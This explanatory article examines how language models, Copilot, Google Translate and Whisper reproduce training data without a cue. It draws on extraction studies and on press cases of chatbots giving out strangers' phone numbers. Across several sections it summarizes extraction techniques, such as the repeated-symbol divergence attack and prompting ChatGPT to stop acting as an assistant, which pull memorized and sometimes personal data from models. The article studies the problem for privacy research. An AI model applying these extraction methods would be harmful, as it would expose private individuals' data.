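# When a model reproduces data the prompt never pointed at

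## What counts as reproducing data the prompt never pointed at

Generative models sometimes output stretches of their training data that have nothing to do with the input. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Llama 2, a language model from Meta, was told to repeat a single symbol forever. The model broke off and produced a passage that opens "The Lord is my shepherd", the first words of Psalm 23, though the prompt didn't mention any subject at all. This was rare, as only one of 500 prompts of this kind produced a match of 50 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of a word).

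Researchers have no settled name for this behaviour and study it under headings such as untargeted extraction, divergence and unconditional generation. A plainer term for all of it is uncued reproduction, which means output that matches training data to which the prompt gave no recognisable pointer. To apply the term, we have to judge that the model reproduced the text from a memorised source and that the prompt did not lead to it, and either judgment can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss.

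### How the text comes out

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A long exact copy is likely only if almost every token has a probability close to 1. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model produces the passage about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99, it produces the passage about three times in five.

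Developers set these probabilities in pretraining, when they run the model over a huge body of text and adjust it to predict each next token better. The resulting base model continues any text it receives as if it were part of a document. Later chat training teaches it to answer requests as an assistant. The psalm came from a base model, and the chat version of Llama 2 produced no 50-token match on the same kind of test. That result doesn't show that chat training had erased the text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times as often when they made it stop responding like an assistant.

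In training corpora, a special start-of-text token marks the start of each document or the gap between two. In unconditional generation, researchers give the model only this token, and it writes a document from scratch. The token still provides some information, because it marks the beginning of a document, where licences and notices tend to appear.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If p is the probability of each candidate, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 when the model is certain and about 6.6 when the probability is spread evenly over 100 tokens. In runs that started from random tokens, Ko and colleagues measured an average of 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a memorized passage. But runs without a memorized passage began at 6.10 bits, so high entropy alone hardly distinguishes the runs that end in recitation.

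### Memorization and extraction

Training is meant to produce some memorization. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the first paper on extraction from large language models, gives the example of GPT-2 completing a San Francisco street address with a correct postcode. The concern is memorization of specific passages. A model has memorized a passage when it gives that passage a higher probability than comparable text that was not in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage.

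A model can memorize a passage and still be very unlikely to generate it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, compared books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. Once they removed a later book's quotations from older sources, a passage from the training data with a probability of about 10⁻²¹ was more likely than anything left in it, and for some books an even lower probability was enough. That is good evidence of memorization, but at that probability it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating the passage at least once.

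The opposite mistake is to treat every copy as proof of memorization. A chat model told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues tested 3,000 sentences of each kind and found equal repetition rates.

In targeted extraction, researchers try to recover a chosen passage. They usually use a prefix test, in which they cue the passage by prompting the model with the opening of a training document, then check whether it continues word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give the example of a training text that reads "My phone number is 555-6789". The prompt is the first four words, and the test succeeds only if the model continues with the number. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) expresses the same idea in symbols: given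 a prefix p from the training data, the model f should produce the suffix s that maximises f(s | p).

In untargeted extraction, any output counts if it matches something in the training data. Nasr and colleagues' definition allows for this because it accepts any prompt that someone without access to that data could construct. Cooper and colleagues note that such prompts may have "no direct relation" to the text the model produces.

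The result depends a good deal on which matches are counted. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, ran a prefix test on three open base models and scored the outputs both ways. The models gave the true continuation of the prompted document in 1.0 to 2.2% of outputs, while 9.0 to 13.6% contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from somewhere in the training corpus. The second count is more lenient because it accepts a match anywhere in an output of up to 256 tokens, but most of the long matches came from documents other than the one the prompt quoted, so a targeted score misses them.

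An untargeted search needs a minimum match length, because short phrases recur in unrelated texts. The usual minimum of 50 tokens comes from Nasr and colleagues, who checked news articles written after the cutoff of a large training corpus. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Fifty tokens is about 37 words according to Cooper and colleagues, and 25 words in the mixture of prose and code that Carlini and colleagues used.

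### No prompt, a meaningless prompt, a prompt about something else

A cue is anything in the input that makes the model more likely to output one stored item than others. An output can lack a cue because the model received no prompt, because the prompt was meaningless, or because the prompt was about something else. Findings from one of these cases do not carry over to the others.

Cross-wiring, in the strict sense, occurs when a meaningful prompt about one subject brings out stored text about another. Barmina and colleagues saw this when everyday sentences led into Bible passages. An empty prompt doesn't qualify because it has no subject for the output to depart from. A meaningless prompt, such as a repeated symbol or a string of random tokens, gives the model material to process but still has no subject, so the psalm that followed the repeated symbol doesn't qualify either.

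Some experiments fall between giving the model no prompt and giving it a prompt about something else. Barmina and colleagues also prompted models with a single common word, which indicates the language and little else. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) used 36 neutral openers, including "Actually," and bare punctuation marks. Both are closer to no prompt.

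Prompts that look unrelated also need checking. Barmina and colleagues drew 2,000 everyday English sentences from a collection written by volunteers, and 826 of them appeared in full in the training corpus of OLMo 3, the largest model they tested. They excluded those sentences because using any of them as a prompt would have been a small prefix test.

A cue can also contain only part of the answer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the target by the length of the target, with adjustments for email addresses and phone numbers. A score of 1 means that the prompt already contains the answer. In the largest model tested, phone numbers reproduced correctly had an average score of 0.85, compared with 0.18 for the rest. Many of the apparent leaks followed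 a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When the researchers asked for lists of phone numbers or email addresses without naming anyone, genuine ones from the training data rarely appeared.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Suppose a match has turned up and the prompt seems innocent. Four explanations compete, and they differ in what they lead one to expect.

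| Explanation | Which text appears | How often | Effect of changing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance match: the output was predictable or coincidental, not memorized | Short or formulaic text | As often as comparable text from outside the training data | The output follows whatever is predictable after the new prompt |
| Default output: with a weak cue, the model falls back on text that was common in training | Licences, scripture, templates and other text with many copies | More often the weaker the cue | Little, if the new prompt is just as weak |
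| Hidden cue: the prompt did point to the text, in a way people overlook | Text that shares a format, a sound or a special token with the prompt | Often, wherever the shared feature occurs | None while the feature stays; removing it stops the output |
| Misdirected retrieval: a prompt about one thing activates the stored trace of another | A particular text, possibly a rare one | Seldom overall, but repeatedly for the prompt that triggers it | A new subject stops the output or brings out a different text |

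A model can match its training data by chance. In Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in the training data, where the sequence occurred once. An earlier version of the model, saved before training had reached the sequence, produced it too, so the model didn't need to have seen the sequence to complete it. Requiring a longer match is the main protection against counting such coincidences. With a prefix test on Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues got a 10-token match for 7.54% of passages from the training data, and estimated that the same test would flag 1.84% of passages the model could not have seen. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A length threshold is not a guarantee, though. Barmina and colleagues verified that one prompt did not appear in full in the training data, but it still shared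 a stretch of 49 tokens with that data.

The results don't fit default output especially well as an explanation for the psalm, although it is the natural first guess because scripture exists in a great many copies. Llama 2 stopped repeating in 78% of the 500 runs, but only one of those runs ended in a long match. If the model defaulted to memorized scripture once the instruction stopped affecting its output, more of them should have.

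Other evidence supports a weaker claim, that models fall back on certain kinds of content. Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 outputs from 16 models and found that each model family favoured different topics. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. DeepSeek's models produced religious text in 4.6% of outputs, against less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Favouring a topic does not show that a model is copying a document. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing text that small models wrote from an empty prompt with text that continued a long document. The unprompted text resembled the training data more, especially in short outputs, and for most models the resemblance faded as the text went on. Image generators behave similarly. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image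 Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) found that Midjourney returned near-identical pictures for unrelated prompts containing terms it did not recognise, as expected if changing a weak prompt has little effect on default output. This repetition does not establish that the pictures come from a training image.

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) looked for recitation and found none, which is evidence against default output. The study forced models into uncertainty, for instance by asking for 25 works by a manga artist who does not exist. The models repeated themselves, produced patterned filler or invented titles. This rules out the simple idea that a model recites whatever it has stored when it lacks knowledge. It is weaker evidence against the explanation in the table, because the prompts still gave a strong cue through their definite subject and list format.

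Hidden cues are hard to exclude because models respond to features that a comparison of letters cannot detect. Stanford AI Lab got the ending of the first Harry Potter book's opening sentence, "perfectly normal, thank you very much", from altered versions of the sentence, including one about a Mr and Mrs Slytherin at number twenty-one. Sound can also be a cue. In the experiments of *Bob's Confetti* (2025), nonsense lyrics that merely sounded like a famous song led a music generator back to the original, with scores of about 0.9, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random lyrics. Anyone who judged the nonsense lyrics by their meaning would have called the result uncued.

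The same flexibility makes misdirected retrieval conceivable. If abstract features of a prompt select the stored text, a prompt on another subject might happen to activate enough of them. The Harry Potter variants do not demonstrate this, since all of them still pointed to the right book. Misdirection is also hard to separate from hidden cues, because once researchers identify the feature that a prompt and a stored text share, that feature can look like a cue nobody had noticed. Researchers can still distinguish the two by rewriting the prompt. If a surface cue triggered the output, the output should persist when they change the subject but keep the format and sound. If the subject itself activated the wrong text, the output should persist when they paraphrase the prompt and disappear when they change the subject.

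## Reports from chatbots, coding assistants and speech recognisers in use

Many of the reports that might be uncued reproduction concern phone numbers. Someone asks a chatbot for a company's number, calls it and reaches a stranger. The model may have memorized the number, the chatbot may have found it on a web page while answering, or the model may have made up digits that happen to be someone's number. Only a memorized number is reproduced training data, and the stranger can't tell which of the three happened.

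### Strangers' phone numbers

In June 2025 Barry Smethurst asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for the helpline of the train operator TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the mobile number of a man in Oxfordshire unconnected with the railway. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* lists the case as an AI incident. According to Robert Booth's report in *The Guardian*, when Smethurst pressed the assistant it gave conflicting explanations, including that the number was fictional and that it might have come from a database. Neither explanation is evidence of the number's source, because a language model keeps no record of where the digits it produces came from.

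Meta told *The Guardian* that it trains the assistant on licensed and public data, not on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp. It added that the man's number was available online and had the same first five digits as TransPennine's real customer service number. The model could have started to write the correct number and, after those five digits, continued with a different number it had memorized, much as a model can complete a memorized document when a prefix test gives it the opening. Luo and colleagues found a similar case, in which a fax number in the prompt led a model to produce a nearly identical phone number.

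The overlap is also consistent with a guess. A model that had learned only the start of the right number would have had to make up the other six digits, which allows a million possible endings. Many of the resulting numbers would belong to somebody, but far fewer would be listed on the web. The public listing therefore suggests that the number came from memory or a live search rather than a guess, but it doesn't show which of the two.

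The evidence for memorization is stronger in the case of Rob Price, a reporter at Business Insider. According to the news site Futurism, strangers added Price to a WhatsApp group and began asking questions in Spanish. They had saved Price's number as "Meta AI" because the assistant had given it out as its own. More people in South America contacted Price for the same reason. Price had included the number in about 300 stories that mentioned Facebook so that readers could send tips. Meta told Business Insider that it had trained the assistant on publicly available information and that this might have included the number.

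Three hundred copies are enough for a model to memorize a number, and the repeated contacts make a lucky guess very unlikely. But a request for Meta's phone number shares its subject with stories about Facebook that end in a phone number, so the prompt probably cued the number, even though it belonged to someone else. The source is also uncertain. Business Insider's parent company had no agreement that let Meta train on its articles, although anyone could read the number online. Price could not reproduce the answer, and the messages stopped after the reporter contacted Meta.

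A model can give out one company's data when the prompt names another company with a similar name. Secret Lab, an Australian company, says a customer asked the Commonwealth Bank for the number of Secretlab, which makes chairs. A member of staff asked ChatGPT and passed on the number it gave, which belonged to one of Secret Lab's directors. Bank staff later repeated the query and got the same result. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT invented the number at random, but the model could have memorized it or ChatGPT could have looked it up. In either case, the company name in the prompt differed from Secret Lab's only by a space.

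Eileen Guo reported further cases in *MIT Technology Review* in May 2026. In one, a software developer in Israel started getting customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out the developer's number. The article also covered research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2026) describes this research as a study of how chatbots can help users find personal information about individuals. That is a different problem from the Israeli case, because a user who types a person's name has supplied a cue, while the people who reached the developer were looking for customer service.

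Live search, rather than memorization, explains some cases. After reading Guo's article, the journalist Matt Novak asked several chatbots for his own phone number (Novak, 2026, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*). ChatGPT gave a real number that was some years out of date, apparently from a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. When asked for another number in California, it found one that belonged to a different Matt Novak. Search results can also be fraudulent. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026), points to Google's AI summaries, which have displayed fake customer service numbers that scammers had planted online.

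### One number for pharmacies, clinics and a bicycle shop

One unusual case comes from Spain. In August 2026 a woman messaged Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy. Her screenshot showed that Gemini Flash, a Google model, had given his number as the pharmacy's. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono…* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports at least eight such calls and messages between August and October. People asked about the price of a gynaecological laser treatment, a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes in Toledo and where to have a car cleaned. When Fernando could trace where they had got his number, the source was nearly always Gemini Flash. The exception was a Russian looking for work as a cook, who had asked ChatGPT for a restaurant's number and been given Fernando's.

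Elia (2026) reports in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* that Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before. Petrini finds it plausible that the assistants are picking up a number that some web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, thinks that the models may have generated the number without drawing on any business listing. Google also told *El País*, which first published the story, that the cause might be hallucination, in which a model presents false output as fact. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), an ordinary web search for the number found nothing.

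The empty search result is evidence against a live lookup, at least one that relied on pages in the search index. It is weaker evidence against memorization, since a page that has since disappeared could still have been in the training data. A former owner of the number would explain its link to one business, but not to a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. To be linked to all four, the number would have to have appeared beside many businesses, perhaps in an old directory or a website template, but no one has produced such a page.

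### How often a made-up number belongs to someone

A rough calculation shows how much weight a single wrong number can bear. Spain's numbering plan reserves for mobile phones the nine-digit numbers that begin with 6, of which there are 100 million, and those that begin with 71 to 74, which add another 40 million. The country's telecoms regulator, the CNMC, counts roughly 60 million mobile lines. If a model picks a valid mobile number at random, the chance that it belongs to someone is

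60 million ÷ 140 million ≈ 0.43

In Britain the chance is lower, at about 0.11. The regulator Ofcom sets aside eight ranges of 100 million numbers each for mobiles, and there are about 90 million subscriptions. Operators receive numbers in blocks and fill some blocks much more than others, so a made-up number that starts with the same digits as a real one may be more likely than average to be in use.

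If a Spanish user gets a wrong number that turns out to be real, memorization would make that outcome at most 1 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.3, times as likely as random invention would. Even this overstates the evidence, because nobody complains when a made-up number is out of service. Reporters hear only about numbers that reached a person, so they can't use the fact that a number is real to infer where it came from.

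A number that keeps coming back is another matter. Two random picks agree with a probability of 1 in 140 million. That figure alone would mislead, though, because chatbots answer a huge number of questions and some coincidences are bound to happen. A better approach is to ask how common wrong numbers would have to be before somebody received eight. If made-up numbers fall evenly on all lines and each line receives λ contacts on average, the expected number of lines with exactly k contacts is

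60,000,000 × e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

For k = 8, this reaches 1 when λ is about 0.42. At that rate, about 20 million Spanish mobile lines, a third of the total, would have received at least one such call or message in the same three months. People would almost certainly have noticed. The result depends on how many of Fernando's eight contacts came from chatbots, and Fernando could not trace them all. If only three did, about 280,000 lines would have received at least one, which is harder to rule out.

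It is therefore unlikely that the model made up numbers with every number equally likely, but Hernández-Orallo's suggestion doesn't require that, because language models do not choose digits evenly. If a model produced one particular number once in every 10,000 times it made up a Spanish mobile number, that number would appear 14,000 times as often as an even spread predicts, or about ten times in 100,000 made-up numbers. Its owner would get calls meant for all sorts of businesses, as Fernando did, even if the number had never been in the training data.

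The ChatGPT case is some evidence against this, though only a single case, since models from two companies would need to have the same odd bias, whereas a shared web source would explain both. A better test would be to ask the models for the numbers of many invented Spanish businesses with web search turned off. If a few numbers made up most of the answers and most of those numbers had never appeared in the training data, Hernández-Orallo would probably be right. If the most common numbers came from old listings, the explanation would be memorization, and the behaviour would be close to default output.

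### Code that Copilot recited

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. In *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (2021), Albert Ziegler of GitHub made the first careful count of recitation in a commercial product, using the company's access to its own training data. He examined 453,780 suggestions that Copilot had made to GitHub employees writing Python. An automatic search looked for stretches of at least 60 words that also appeared in the training code. Each bracket or punctuation mark counted as a word, and the average line of code contains about ten words.

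The search flagged 473 suggestions, and 185 remained after Ziegler removed near-duplicates. Most of these were chance matches: repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or code that solved a simple task in almost the only way possible. The other 41 were recitations. That is about one in 11,000 suggestions, and a programmer would have met one roughly every ten weeks.

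The 41 cases fit default output well. Every recited passage appeared in at least ten files of the training code, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot tended to recite near the start of a file, where it had little context. In one empty file, it suggested the GNU General Public License, a software licence it had seen more than 700,000 times in training. An empty file, like a start-of-text token, gives some reason to expect a licence, but no reason to expect this one over any other.

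In a well-known example from July 2021, the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a recording of Copilot producing both cued and uncued output. The prompt pointed to a famous function from the video game Quake III, and Copilot reproduced it, including a profane comment by the original programmers. Copilot then added a licence and a copyright notice that did not belong to the code. Nothing in the prompt called for that particular licence, but one piece of boilerplate often accompanies another, and a model trained on source files would have learned to put some licence there.

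Ziegler's count covers only one language and one group of users, and its threshold of 60 words misses short copies such as a password or a phone number. But unlike the phone-number reports, the study includes a search of the training data and a total number of outputs to compare the matches with. GitHub later gave users a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code.

### Scripture from nonsense and subtitle credits from silence

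Translation systems showed similar behaviour some years earlier. In July 2018 Jon Christian reported for the technology site Motherboard that Google Translate turned nonsense into religious prophecy. Users who typed "dog" over and over and asked for a translation from Maori into English got a warning about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus. Repeated syllables labelled as Somali produced sentences resembling the Old Testament. Google said that nonsense input produced nonsense output.

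Sean Colbath, who worked on machine translation at BBN Technologies, gave Motherboard a more specific explanation. Languages such as Maori and Somali have far less translated text than major languages, but the Bible exists in nearly all of them, so it may have made up a large part of their training data. That would explain why the system produced prophecies by default, but Google did not publish the training data, so the explanation remained a conjecture. Much of the output was also garbled and may have had the style of scripture without copying a verse.

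Later research supports part of Colbath's account. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) made small changes to source sentences and checked whether the translation lost all connection with them. Sentences the model had memorized were especially prone to this. They also traced some detached translations to mismatched sentence pairs in the training data. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) found that the problem was concentrated in languages with little training data, and traced some toxic output to that data. These findings support a narrower claim than "nonsense in, nonsense out", namely that a specific flaw in the training data can cause a detached translation.

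Cases from speech recognition are the easiest to identify because some of the output includes the name of its source. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes recordings, and the half of it that produces text works much like a language model with sound as its prompt. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. When a recording contains silence, Whisper sometimes writes subtitle credits for people or organisations that had nothing to do with the recording. Users have reported a credit to the broadcaster ZDF when the language was set to German, and one to the volunteer subtitlers of Amara.org when working in French.

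Such a credit is far shorter than 50 tokens, but it is still good evidence of memorization, because a model could hardly produce the name of a real subtitling organisation from silence without having seen it. It is less clear that the output is uncued. Subtitlers often put their credits at the end of a video, where nobody is speaking. If Whisper's training data paired silence with credits often enough, then silence is a hidden cue, even though a listener would hear nothing, and the model is doing what its training rewarded. The language setting then determines which credit the model produces.

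*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) measured how often Whisper makes things up in ordinary use. The researchers used it to transcribe 13,140 segments of speech from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and this was more likely in segments with more non-speech. Some additions sounded like a YouTube presenter thanking the audience, but others were invented stories with no known source. The 1% includes both kinds, so the rate of reproduced training text must be lower.

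Two studies from 2025 tested Whisper on sounds without speech. Barański and colleagues, in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, played it many kinds of noise and found that a limited set of phrases kept recurring, so they could list those phrases and delete them from later transcripts. If the phrases are default output, we would expect a small set that hardly depends on the kind of noise. Wang and colleagues, in *Calm-Whisper*, looked for the origin of these phrases inside the model. They examined its attention heads, components that control which earlier information the model draws on. Just three of the 20 heads in each layer of the model's text-producing half accounted for more than 75% of the hallucinations on a collection of city noises. Retraining those three heads on recordings without speech removed over 80% of such output and barely affected the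 accuracy of real transcripts.

### What a screenshot leaves out

A user's screenshot shows the question and the answer, but not how the chatbot produced the answer. The chatbot may have searched the web and copied a number from a page without displaying a link, so the same wrong number could come from the model's memory one day and from a web page the next. It may also have received instructions from its developer that the user never saw. Companies change their models too, so a failed attempt to reproduce an answer, like Price's, may only mean that the system has changed.

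Searching the web for the number is a weak substitute for searching the training data. A hit shows only that the model could have seen the number, and a search without hits shows only that the number isn't in the search index today. Meta and Google could settle the matter by searching their training data for the digits and checking whether the chatbot had used a search tool, but their published replies don't report these checks. Calling the number a "hallucination" doesn't settle whether it was memorized, because the word covers both made-up numbers and memorized ones that the model has attached to the wrong business.

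Press reports can't provide a rate either, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people asked for a phone number and got the right one, or got a wrong one that was out of service. Fernando learned the cause only because an angry customer sent a screenshot, and most people who get a puzzling call assume the caller misdialled.

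## Generating without a prompt and searching the whole training corpus

The press reports included neither a total number of outputs nor a search of the training data. Researchers can count the outputs and search the training data when a model's developers publish that data. They can also generate text without a prompt, so no prompt could have pointed to the reproduced text.

### GPT-2 as the starting point

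The method goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* generated 600,000 samples from the model, each 256 tokens long. A third of the samples began from the start-of-text token alone. Another third began the same way, but with the first 20 tokens sampled more randomly to vary the openings. The rest began with five to ten tokens from a web page.

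The researchers couldn't check all 600,000 samples by hand, so they ranked them by signs of memorization, for instance whether the largest version of GPT-2 gave a sample a much higher probability than a smaller version did, and inspected 1,800 that ranked near the top. They searched for the text on Google, and OpenAI then compared the samples with its unreleased training data. Memorized text appeared in 604 of the 1,800. Of these, 191 were generated with no prompt, 140 with a more random opening, and 273 with an opening taken from web text.

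*Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives a copying rate of at least 0.1%, which is 604 divided by 600,000. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because the calculation counts the 598,200 uninspected samples as containing no copies.

Much of the text is consistent with default output. With no prompt, GPT-2 wrote out the whole MIT software licence, and several hundred of the 200,000 plain samples repeated the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live. But some of the 604 memorized samples contained much rarer text. One random string of 87 characters came from a single web page, where it appeared ten times. About 13% of the 604 included names or contact details. Wallace and colleagues warned that a customer service chatbot might accidentally give out such details, and four years later WhatsApp's assistant gave Barry Smethurst a stranger's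 number.

The researchers also tried to extract the 273 web-seeded passages from GPT-2 a second time. The model reproduced none of them reliably from the same five to ten tokens as before, but it reproduced nearly all of them with high probability when given all the text up to the point where the memorized passage began. GPT-2 had generated most of that text itself, continuing from a short opening until it happened to produce a sentence that led into a memorized document, which it then reproduced.

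This complicates the idea of an uncued output, because nothing the user typed cued the recitation, but the model's full context contained a strong cue by the time the recitation began. Small changes to the text just before a memorized passage can greatly affect how much of it the model recites correctly. GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly after "3.14159" and the first 799 after "pi is 3.14159".

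A model's own text can also lead it from one stored document to another. In one sample, GPT-2 wrote a news story about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and named as the killer someone who had died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. No training document mentioned both the murder and this person. This resembles cross-wiring, with the model's own output in place of the prompt. A simpler explanation is that a murder story needs a name for the accused, and GPT-2 may have used one it had learned from other stories about killings.

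Checking by hand limited the GPT-2 study to a few hundred confirmed copies. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of several open models and automatically matched all of it against the training data. In that much text, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reproduced about 590,000 different 50-token sequences from its training data. When they generated 500 times as much, the total passed 30 million. A count of extracted passages therefore means little without the number of samples, and a rate per output is easier to compare.

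### Five settings, from no prompt to a training document

Barmina and colleagues measured such rates in June 2026 with a framework called PROPME. It compares what a model reproduces when nobody is trying to extract anything with what the same model reproduces in a prefix test. The researchers needed models with a fully public training corpus, which excludes most models that people can download. They chose three:

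- Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text.
- DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text, from a corpus called Dynaword, and one-third Common Pile.
- OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma 3, a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens that consists mostly of web pages.

The researchers gave each model five kinds of input. The first was only the start-of-text token, and the second added one common word, such as "The". The third was everyday sentences, and the fourth was sentences from sources that the model had not seen but that resembled its training data, such as Wikipedia articles created after that data was collected. The researchers screened both sets of sentences against the training corpus. The fifth input, a prefix test, was the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 training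 documents.

The researchers generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each setting. In settings with a prompt, they sampled ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. They tested DFM Decoder against both of its corpora, which made four pairs of model and corpus and 200,000 outputs in all.

The researchers wrote a program called SIMPLETRACE to search for copies. It uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows each one. Because the index is sorted, the program can jump to a phrase without reading the rest, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The index for Dolma 3 takes up 52 terabytes.

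For each token in an output, SIMPLETRACE finds the longest stretch of text that starts there and occurs word for word in the corpus. It keeps the stretches with the least common tokens (13 stretches for a 256-token output) and retrieves up to ten documents that contain each one. If two stretches overlap, the program joins them only when the combined text also occurs in the corpus. Without this check, fragments from two documents could look like one long copy. The researchers tested the program on 360 passages from the three corpora. It found the exact text every time and the source document in 357 cases. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents.

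The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus. It leaves out matches in which the model only repeated one phrase.

| Model and corpus | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Opening of a training document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
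| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

In three of the four rows, copying is common with no prompt, falls when the model receives a single word and almost disappears when it receives an everyday sentence. We would expect this pattern if the copies were default output. Copying then rises again as the prompt gets closer to the training data, because the prompt starts to act as a cue.

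DFM Decoder on Common Pile is the exception, but the reason supports the same explanation. With no prompt, the model mostly wrote Danish, so it had little chance to copy English documents. Prompting it with one English word raised the rate from 1.9% to 6.5%. The further training used only 1.5% as many tokens as Comma had already seen, yet it changed what the model wrote by default. It had much less effect on what the model could still recite, since the rate on the Common Pile prefix test fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%.

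### The propensity score

To compare models, Barmina and colleagues calculate a propensity score. If *f*ₚ is the rate of copying in one of the four ordinary settings and *f*꜀ is the rate in the prefix test, the score is

*f*ₚ ÷ (*f*ₚ + *f*꜀)

A score of 0.5 means that the two rates are equal, and a higher score means that the model copies more when nobody is trying to extract anything. For OLMo 3 with no prompt, the table gives

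41.4 ÷ (41.4 + 9.0) = 0.821

which agrees with the published score. Rounding matters more when the rates are small. For OLMo 3 with everyday sentences, the same calculation gives 0.8 ÷ 9.8 = 0.082, while the published score is 0.079. The 0.8% in the table stands for 77 outputs out of about 10,000, and using 0.77 removes the discrepancy.

The score is a ratio, so it doesn't distinguish a model that copies often in both settings from one that seldom copies in either. Anything that skews either rate also skews the score. OLMo 3's high score depends heavily on code, which made up 82% of what it wrote without a prompt. When the researchers counted only outputs in ordinary language, long matches appeared in 8.7% of outputs with no prompt and 6.3% in the prefix test, for a score of 0.58. Copying was still at least as common without a prompt, but the gap was much smaller.

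Only about 7 in 10,000 of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs matched the corpus from the first token to the last, so the 41.4% rate does not mean that the model usually copied whole documents when it copied. The longest copied stretch averaged 53 tokens, in outputs of up to 256.

### When one document's opening leads to another document

The result closest to cross-wiring comes from the prefix test, where most long matches appeared to come from documents other than the one the prompt quoted. Comma produced a long match in 13.6% of outputs, but it reproduced the next 50 tokens of the right document in only 2.15%. If every correct continuation is also one of the long matches, the remainder is

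13.6 − 2.15 = 11.45 percentage points

and 11.45 ÷ 13.6 is about 84%. By this estimate, roughly five out of six long matches came from somewhere other than the continuation that the prompt pointed to. The same subtraction gives 83 to 90% for the other three pairs.

The figure is an estimate because a long match can lie anywhere in the output, while a correct continuation has to begin at the first token. Suppose Comma produced one wrong word early on and then reproduced 100 tokens of the right document. This would count as a long match but not as a correct continuation, so the subtraction would wrongly assign it to another document. The subtraction can also undercount, because it would miss output that completed the right passage and then drifted into a different document. The researchers also ignored differences in spacing when they checked continuations, but not when they looked for long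 matches.

Even if the 84% is about right, some of those matches may still fit the subject of the prompt. Barmina and colleagues inspected 76 of Comma's prefix-test outputs with long matches. Code made up much of 51 of them, and 28 contained a licence or copyright notice. A licence is a likely continuation of a prompt that opens a program, and thousands of other programs may contain the same licence, so the output can match another document and still suit the prompt. To show cross-wiring in the strict sense, someone would have to compare the subject of each prompt with the subject of the document its output matched.

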